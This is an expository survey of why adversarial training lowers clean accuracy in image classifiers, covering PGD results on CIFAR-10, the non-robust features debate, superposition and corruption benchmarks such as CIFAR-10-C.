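Mądry and colleagues obtained robustness to multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10, and the fall in clean accuracy was much larger. They trained two versions of a residual network, a common design in which each block adds a correction to its input. The wide version had ten times as many filters in most of its layers. The budget was 8 brightness levels throughout:

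| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under PGD | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| Simple | One-step attack | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.012 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.004 |
| Wide | One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.006 |
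| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.022 |

In the wide network, PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The trained network made more than two and a half times as many errors on clean images. These figures come from one early training recipe, and the loss of clean accuracy is not fixed. RobustBench lists a 2021 model with 91.47% clean and 62.83% robust accuracy at the same maximum perturbation size.

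Training on a stronger attack lowered clean accuracy more. In the wide network, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the one-step attack and 7.9 with PGD. In the simple network, it fell by 5.3 and 13.3 points. The one-step attack produced a narrow set of perturbations that the networks could memorize. After training on it, both networks were more accurate on one-step adversarial examples than on clean images, another case of label leaking, and neither had any resistance to PGD.

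The loss also grew with the budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained the simple network at several budgets, on PGD examples alone and on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. They measured robust accuracy at the training budget:

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Clean accuracy, half and half | Robust accuracy, all adversarial | Robust accuracy, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
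| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

With fully adversarial batches, clean accuracy fell by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points, so each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the drop. Clean accuracy also fell further as the ℓ2 budget grew, by 0.4 points at a budget of 0.08, 3.8 at 0.31 and 16.5 at 1.25.

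Larger networks helped because robust classification needs a more complicated boundary. A robust classifier has to place the whole box around each training image on the correct side of the boundary, not just the image itself. A boundary that passes between the images may still cut through their boxes, and a network too small to bend its boundary around the boxes has to fail on some images. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case on MNIST, where their smallest networks learned the digits well in ordinary training but gave every digit the same label after PGD training.

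### Why MNIST was a special case

On MNIST, PGD training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8% in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. The drop was about a twentieth of the one on CIFAR-10, even though the budget was more than nine times as large.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that MNIST images are "essentially binary", since each pixel records either ink or no ink. Suppose a network first turns pixel values below 0.5 into 0 and those above 0.5 into 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, but the threshold undoes both changes. The attacker can flip only the few grey pixels at the edges of strokes, so thresholding makes the network robust while discarding little that it needs to recognise the digit. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of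 their MNIST network had learned thresholds of this kind.

Robust accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3, so the thresholds seem to have been tuned to the training budget. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, all of which failed above 0.3.

Colour photographs offer no such shortcut. Under a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can move a pixel at 120 and a pixel at 136 to the same value, 128. The attacker can also erase any pattern that differs from its background by 8 levels or less. A network that ignores such differences loses shading and texture that may help it tell a cat from a dog. MNIST was therefore a poor guide to photographs. The small networks of 2013 and 2014 also overfitted somewhat, which a regulariser could correct.

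### Testing the simple explanations

Poor optimisation can lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reported that PGD training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, traced this drop to a network that had not finished learning, even after many passes through the data. When they changed how they set the random starting weights, training converged faster and the drop disappeared, with no loss of robustness. The same change made no difference to ordinary training.

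On CIFAR-10, poor optimisation does not explain the drop in clean accuracy. The wide network's final training loss was 0.022, which means it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 98%, even on attacked images. Raghunathan and colleagues report that its training accuracy was 100% with and without the attack. PGD may still have missed the worst perturbations during training. But switching from the one-step attack to PGD made the drop in clean accuracy larger, so there is little reason to expect a perfect attack to remove it.

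The training results also show that limited network size explains only part of the drop in clean accuracy. The simple network was too small to fit the attacked training images. Its final training loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of only 33% for the correct label, and its clean accuracy fell by 13.3 points. The wide network could fit every attacked training image, but its clean accuracy still fell by 7.9 points, a drop about 40% smaller than the simple network's.

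Perhaps a network trained only on perturbed images does worse on clean ones because it never practises on them. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by varying the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32:

| Adversarial images per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
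| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Adding clean images back to the training data recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, but in this experiment the training protected only against one-step attacks. Mixing helped less against PGD on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, half-clean batches recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of clean accuracy lost in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, and robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Mixing mostly shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Too little training on clean images is also unlikely to explain the wide network's lower clean accuracy, because that network labelled every clean training image correctly after training on perturbed ones.

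These results also count against Kurakin and colleagues' explanation for ImageNet, at least when it is applied to CIFAR-10. A regulariser that constrains a network too strongly should raise its error on the training set. The wide network made no errors on the training set, with or without an attack. Its additional mistakes appeared only on new images, so it had become worse at generalising.

### Method, data or task

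One of the three remaining explanations was that the training method was at fault. Many different functions fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, and adversarial training might steer a network towards one that does badly on new images even though a better one exists. A second was that the 50,000 training images are too few to determine a robust classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues listed both possibilities. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even in a simple model of the data. If a shortage of data is the cause, enough additional images should close the gap.

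Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the task itself causes the drop in clean accuracy. They constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on. If classifying photographs resembles that problem, neither better training nor more images can eliminate the drop entirely.

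## The loss explained by useful but fragile features (2018–2019)

Tsipras and colleagues proposed that ordinary training reaches high clean accuracy partly by using non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary data but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse. Adversarial training stops a classifier from using these features, so it loses any accuracy that only they could provide. The researchers proved that this happens in their artificial problem. They did not analyse random noise, but the same problem shows why noise has no such effect.

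### One strong feature and many weak ones

Every example in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input values. The first value is a strong feature, equal to y with probability p and to −y otherwise. The other d values are weak features, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature does so only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign gives the right label 99.997% of the time. In general, the accuracy of this average is Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.

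An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.04y to −0.04y. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the other label, and the accuracy of their average drops to 0.003%, even though each one has moved by less than a twelfth of its standard deviation. The same budget can only reduce the strong feature's magnitude from 1 to 0.92, which leaves its sign unchanged.

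The following calculation for random noise is separate from the results of Tsipras and colleagues. If each value moves by +0.08 or −0.08 at random, the 10,000 independent shifts mostly cancel. The average then moves by about 0.08/100 = 0.0008, and the average's error rate rises from 3.2 to 3.3 in 100,000.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Random ±0.08 on every value | Worst case within 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
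| Sign of the averaged weak features | 99.997% | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The two kinds of training therefore favour different classifiers. On noisy data, the average is still far more accurate than the strong feature, so a classifier trained with noise keeps relying on it and remains vulnerable to worst-case perturbations. Stronger noise does not change this. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.2 on every value to lower the average's accuracy to 95%, and that much noise would lower the strong feature's accuracy to about 66%.

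The attack changes a weak feature's average contribution to the margin from +0.04 times its weight to −0.04 times its weight, so any positive weight on the feature now lowers the margin on average. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training of a support vector machine gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. They also proved that adversarial training puts zero weight on all the weak features, which makes both accuracies equal to p. In the example, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points.

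### Why no classifier gets both

The trade-off is not specific to support vector machines. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

when the attacker's budget is at least 2η.

This happens because the attack produces inputs that also occur naturally. Among 10,000 clean examples, the strong feature is wrong in about 500, where it contradicts the weak features. The attack creates the same contradiction in the other 9,500 by reversing their weak features. A classifier cannot tell these two groups apart, so it must follow the strong feature at the same rate in both, even though doing so gives the correct label only in the attacked group.

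A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only 100 mistakes in 10,000 examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of the 500 natural cases, or 20%. Under attack, it is then right in at most 20% of the 9,500 cases, which is 1,900 of the 10,000, or 19%. In the other 500 attacked examples, all the evidence favours the wrong label, and a classifier could get these right only by making many more mistakes on clean data.

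With p = 0.95, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 95%, which it can reach using only the strong feature. At 96% clean accuracy the limit falls to 76%, and at 99.9% it falls to 1.9%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the theorem holds even if the distribution is known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s and 7s apart. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the perturbation budget. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it could use only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

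### Separating the features of real images

Nobody can list the weak features of a photograph in advance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used trained networks to separate weak features from robust ones.

They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two labels, its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach within the budget. In the artificial problem, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attack reduces to 0.82. The average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.97, which an attack reduces to −0.97.

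To build a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The network's last layer computes its scores from a list of internal numbers, which they treated as the features the network uses. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its internal numbers nearly matched those of the first. They gave the new image the first image's label. Other patterns left over from the random starting image were unrelated to that label, so they could not help a network learn. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network.

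They then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
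| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" images produced a partly robust network without using any adversarial examples, so a network's vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as the training method. The network was still much less robust than one trained adversarially. Part of the gap arose because the original test images differed from the "robust" training images. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, a network of this kind had a robust accuracy of 62% on new images made by the same procedure, compared with 48% on the original test images.

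A second experiment tested whether fragile features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong label, and used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that label. They then stored the perturbed image with the wrong label. They chose the label at random in one version of the dataset and used the next label on the list in the other, so every perturbed cat was labeled "deer". To a person, both datasets look like ordinary photographs with incorrect labels.

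Networks trained on these datasets nevertheless classified ordinary test images correctly much of the time:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals in nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because every visible cat in that dataset is labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible features would call test cats deer and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so its accuracy must come mainly from the perturbations. These contained patterns that the first network associated with deer and that also occur in real photographs of deer. When Ilyas and colleagues made this dataset's perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy was only 5.8%.

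Shared patterns could also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-label dataset. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from this dataset.

None of these experiments measures how much of the clean-accuracy loss comes from giving up fragile features. The amount depends on how much information those features add to the robust ones. If a faint texture identifies only the frogs that a network already recognises by their shape, dropping it doesn't lower clean accuracy. In the artificial problem, the weak features do add information, because Tsipras and colleagues built the strong feature to be wrong 5% of the time.

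### When the attacker and the data measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem with two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. It gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small shift there is strong evidence about the label.

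An attacker with an ℓ2 budget pays the same price for a shift in every direction. A small movement along a low-variance direction therefore costs the attacker little but changes the classifier's score a great deal. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, their measure of the attacker's damage is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions. They also showed that adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces the covariance by

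½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ falls as the budget grows. With a tiny budget, λ is very large and the formula returns Σ. With a larger budget, the identity matrix has more influence and the classifier relies less on low-variance directions, even though they are useful on clean data.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the exact classifier with the fewest errors under attack. Its weights are

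w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖w‖₂ = ε

Kumano used it to study networks that learn new tasks from labelled examples in their input, and showed that adversarial training can lower their clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

A made-up example with two features shows the size of the effect. Let the first have mean 2y and standard deviation 1, and the second mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the better predictor, since its mean is three standard deviations from zero, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can reverse it. Kumano's formula then gives τ ≈ 0.26:

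| Classifier | Weight on the second feature relative to the first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | 15 | 99.98% | 29% |
| Best on data with Gaussian noise of 0.03 | 14 | 99.98% | 33% |
| Best under attack | 0.7 | 98.6% | 94% |

The middle row applies because Gaussian noise with variance σ² changes the covariance of the data to Σ + σ²I. The best classifier for noisy data has weights (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, the same form as the robust one. Noise augmentation could produce the robust classifier, with the same loss of clean accuracy, but only if σ² were as large as τ, which here means a standard deviation of about 0.51 in every direction. With two features, such noise is not much longer than the attacker's perturbation, but in a CIFAR-10 image it would be about 56 times as long as the usual ℓ2 budget.

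Ilyas and colleagues therefore expected that added noise would affect non-robust features more than robust ones, and that a network would rely on them less. The Gaussian problem supports this for strong noise and an ℓ2 attacker. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where an ℓ∞ attacker perturbs many equally noisy features, noise never makes the strong feature the better choice.

### Does the loss have to occur?

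Both artificial problems were designed so that the most accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged implicitly assuming that no classifier for their task is both robust and very accurate. People seem to classify photographs both robustly and accurately, which counts against the assumption for real images, as do later measurements of the distance between classes in real image datasets.

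Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They also replied that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on non-robust features for their accuracy, so adversarial training would still lower it. The second reply is easier to defend, but it means dropping the claim that the loss is unavoidable. The loss would then reflect what networks learn in practice, and better methods might reduce it.

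Ilyas and colleagues described a problem of this second type. Many classifiers separate its two classes perfectly. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is also perfectly robust. The presence of non-robust features therefore does not imply that a robust classifier must be less accurate.

Results on Gaussian data may also fail to hold for images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple two-class task in which a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker that effectively mislabels almost all of its training data. Nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10. A proof about Gaussian data can therefore establish that a mechanism is possible, but measuring how much it matters for images requires experiments on them.

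### Adversarial examples without useful features

If adversarial examples come from flaws in a particular network, removing those flaws should not lower clean accuracy. Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples do come from such flaws. He trained one network as the target and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that made the target predict a chosen wrong label while the other ten still predicted the correct one. This kept the attack from exploiting most patterns that all the networks had learned from the data.

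He then repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, always using the next label on the list. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, he found:

| Perturbations | Fool the target | Fool a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on them, true labels | Same network, scored against next labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

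His perturbations fooled the target almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned only the shifted labels, such as calling cats deer, and nothing about the true ones. Even with ordinary PGD at this budget, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, so visible features had the greater influence. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it matched the true labels more often, at 33.2% versus 27.3% for the shifted ones.

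Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9 on this task. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports related results on MNIST and CIFAR datasets. When a network has fitted a mislabelled training image, an attacker can often create an adversarial example by moving a nearby image towards it.

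In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argued that fixing flaws will therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support the link between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

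This leaves open how common each kind of weakness is. Adversarial training must address both, but only the useful features explain why it would lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same division and calls examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

### What the mislabelled images teach

Another objection is that a network can learn from faint traces of robust features in the mislabelled images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that these traces explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy reached by a network trained on the random-label version. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Choosing the new labels at random removes their connection with the original feature, but perturbing a cat towards "dog" lowers its value to 0.9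 and perturbing it towards "cat" raises it to 1.1. A network can learn from this difference. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and pointed out that the next-label version prevents this leakage because its robust features consistently indicate the wrong class.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) questioned the definition of a "non-robust feature", which includes a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Nakkiran went further and argued that, under this definition, every dataset has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition was too loose but replied that their experiment was stricter. If the perturbations had changed only a useless component, a network trained on the next-label images would have learned the wrong visible features and failed on the test set.

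Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues considered this the same explanation in different words. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that label can learn the same association, but this helps it recognize real frogs only because frogs do tend to appear against green backgrounds.

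*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised training. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them. This objection matters less for the accuracy loss, because a pattern that helps only in ordinary supervised training still raises the clean accuracy of a classifier trained that way, and adversarial training can still remove it.

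Newer evidence about transfer also fits this explanation less neatly. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary networks, even between convolutional networks and vision transformers. If only non-robust features caused transfer, examples from adversarially trained networks should transfer less, because those networks have dropped such features. These examples probably disturb features that are more robust and that nearly every classifier uses. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that hand-designed features also provide no defence against examples made for neural networks. Patterns in the data explain such a widely shared weakness more easily than flaws in one network do, but some of those patterns may not be fragile.

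### Many features in few dimensions

Since 2025, several researchers have traced adversarial examples to the way networks store information. A layer with n numbers can hold n features without overlap if their directions are perpendicular. It can hold many more if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

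In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.05. The target changes by 0.5 if all the effects have the same sign, but typically by only 0.05 if the signs are random. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training limits the average interference while adversarial training limits the maximum, which would explain why only adversarial training reduces superposition.

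Among small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The evidence from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet was indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, worked better on more robust networks, and PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers.

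Superposition would explain the accuracy loss because a network that has to keep its features further apart can store fewer of them, which leaves it less information for classifying clean images. Larger networks should then lose less accuracy, as the wide network did on CIFAR-10 in 2017. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not tell how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability or to the accuracy loss.

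In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. In their artificial task, the inputs contain separate evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They forced a network to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there were classes, so its representations of the classes overlapped. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct label stayed the same. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those they had predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored about 0. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson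 and colleagues do not regard superposition as necessary for vulnerability, and they present it as a complement to explanations based on the data.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected the reduction in superposition to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. In its version of the 100-feature task, 30 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the set-up made it likely. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input length, more than four times the largest value a small feature could take. The small features also contributed very little to the reconstruction error, so dropping them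 barely increased it. In photographs, the fragile features that matter are those whose loss substantially lowers clean accuracy, and nobody has yet identified them in a large network.

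## Noise augmentation and adversarial training on naturally corrupted images (2019–2026)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's error rate in random noise largely predicts the distance to its nearest adversarial example. This suggests that worst-case perturbations are related to the noise, blur, fog and file compression that degrade real photographs, even though none of these depends on the classifier and random noise almost never points towards its nearest error.

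### Predicting the nearest error

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ρ from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel value crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−ρ/σ), because only the component towards the boundary matters. Solving for the distance gives

ρ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number that a standard Gaussian draw falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% in noise of 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself typically has a length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times as much. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only 0.17 and would usually fall short of the boundary. A classifier with many dimensions and a few errors in noise should therefore have adversarial examples very close to its images, even if nothing about its boundary is unusual.

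The distance to the nearest error also grows very slowly as the error rate falls. In noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases that distance only from 0.23 to 0.48.

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They also used PGD to search for the nearest error to each image, up to a distance of 1. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the public adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the straight line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further from the images than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

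The formula can fit individual images less well. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur.

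### A limit for boundaries of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, limits how far most of an image's noisy copies can be from a network's errors, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The errors therefore cannot form a compact clump that noise hits 1% of the time while most noisy copies stay far from it.

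The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is named after the problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, which a circle solves. For Gaussian noise, the corresponding shape is the region on one side of a flat boundary. Among error regions with the same error rate, this one takes in the fewest additional noisy copies when it is widened by a fixed distance, so any other shape brings errors closer to the typical noisy copy. If the error rate is 1% in noise with standard deviation 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. For comparison, two such copies of a CIFAR-10 image are typically about 7.8 apart.

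Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit, attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each image with 200 steps of PGD. The distances from the noisy images to the nearest errors were already close to the largest the limit allows. To move errors further away, a network would have to make fewer mistakes in noise, and most of the benefit of adversarial training on noisy CIFAR-10 images came from this reduction in mistakes. The required error rate falls quickly as the distance grows. Even in noise of 0.6, a typical distance above 5 would require an error rate below 1 in 10¹⁵.

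The theorem applies to noisy images, however, and not to the clean originals. A network could in principle have no errors near any clean image but still have errors close to the noisy copies. The adversarially trained MNIST network comes close to this. It withstands small ℓ∞ perturbations by thresholding the pixels, but in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Noise that strong pushes about 5% of black pixels past a threshold of 0.5, and thresholding then turns them fully white.

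On photographs, adversarial robustness and accuracy in noise were linked closely enough for noise tests to identify ineffective defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that only made gradients useless to the attacker, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Fifteen kinds of corruption

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of degraded test images that became the standard measure of corruption robustness. They contain 15 main corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. Most of these corruptions are much larger than the perturbations an attacker is allowed. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured average ℓ2 sizes on CIFAR-10-C at the highest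 severity that ranged from 2.4 for JPEG compression to 13 for brightness, compared with a usual attack budget of 0.5.

The published ImageNet-C images are JPEGs, and the compression added faint artefacts. A noise-trained network scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise themselves, but only 10% on the published files. ImageNet-C results are therefore comparable only when researchers used the same version of the images.

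On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network, one trained with Gaussian noise of up to 0.1, and the public network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Averaging their results within groups gives:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 kinds) | 58% | 88% | 78% |
| Blur (5 kinds) | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Pixelation, JPEG and elastic distortion | 79% | 87% | 84% |
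| Snow and brightness | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Contrast | 92% | 59% | 77% |
| All 15 | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Fog, highest severity | 77% | 38% | 44% |
| Contrast, highest severity | 86% | 19% | 55% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on random noise, as the distance formula predicts. Adversarial training and noise training each raised average accuracy by about five points, but both did badly on fog and reduced contrast. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network correctly labelled fewer than one in five low-contrast images, not much better than guessing among ten labels.

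Noise augmentation and adversarial training differed more on clean images and under attack. For networks trained in nearly the same way, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reported a clean accuracy of 96.3% after ordinary training, 93.7% with noise and 87.3% after adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found that noise augmentation gave moderate protection against attacks and adversarial training gave more. Sutton and colleagues later found that similar noise gave their two-class networks no protection, so even this moderate benefit is not dependable.

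An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 turns out to be a poor choice for corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with several budgets and noise levels, and kept the setting with the best average on CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| Noise of 0.05 on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 71.5% | 58.4% |
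| Noise of 0.1 on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. With a large budget, the fall in clean accuracy outweighs the added robustness, because a network that misclassifies a clean image will usually misclassify a degraded copy too. Choosing the settings on the test corruptions slightly inflates every trained network's accuracy, but a check on four other corruptions led to almost the same choices.

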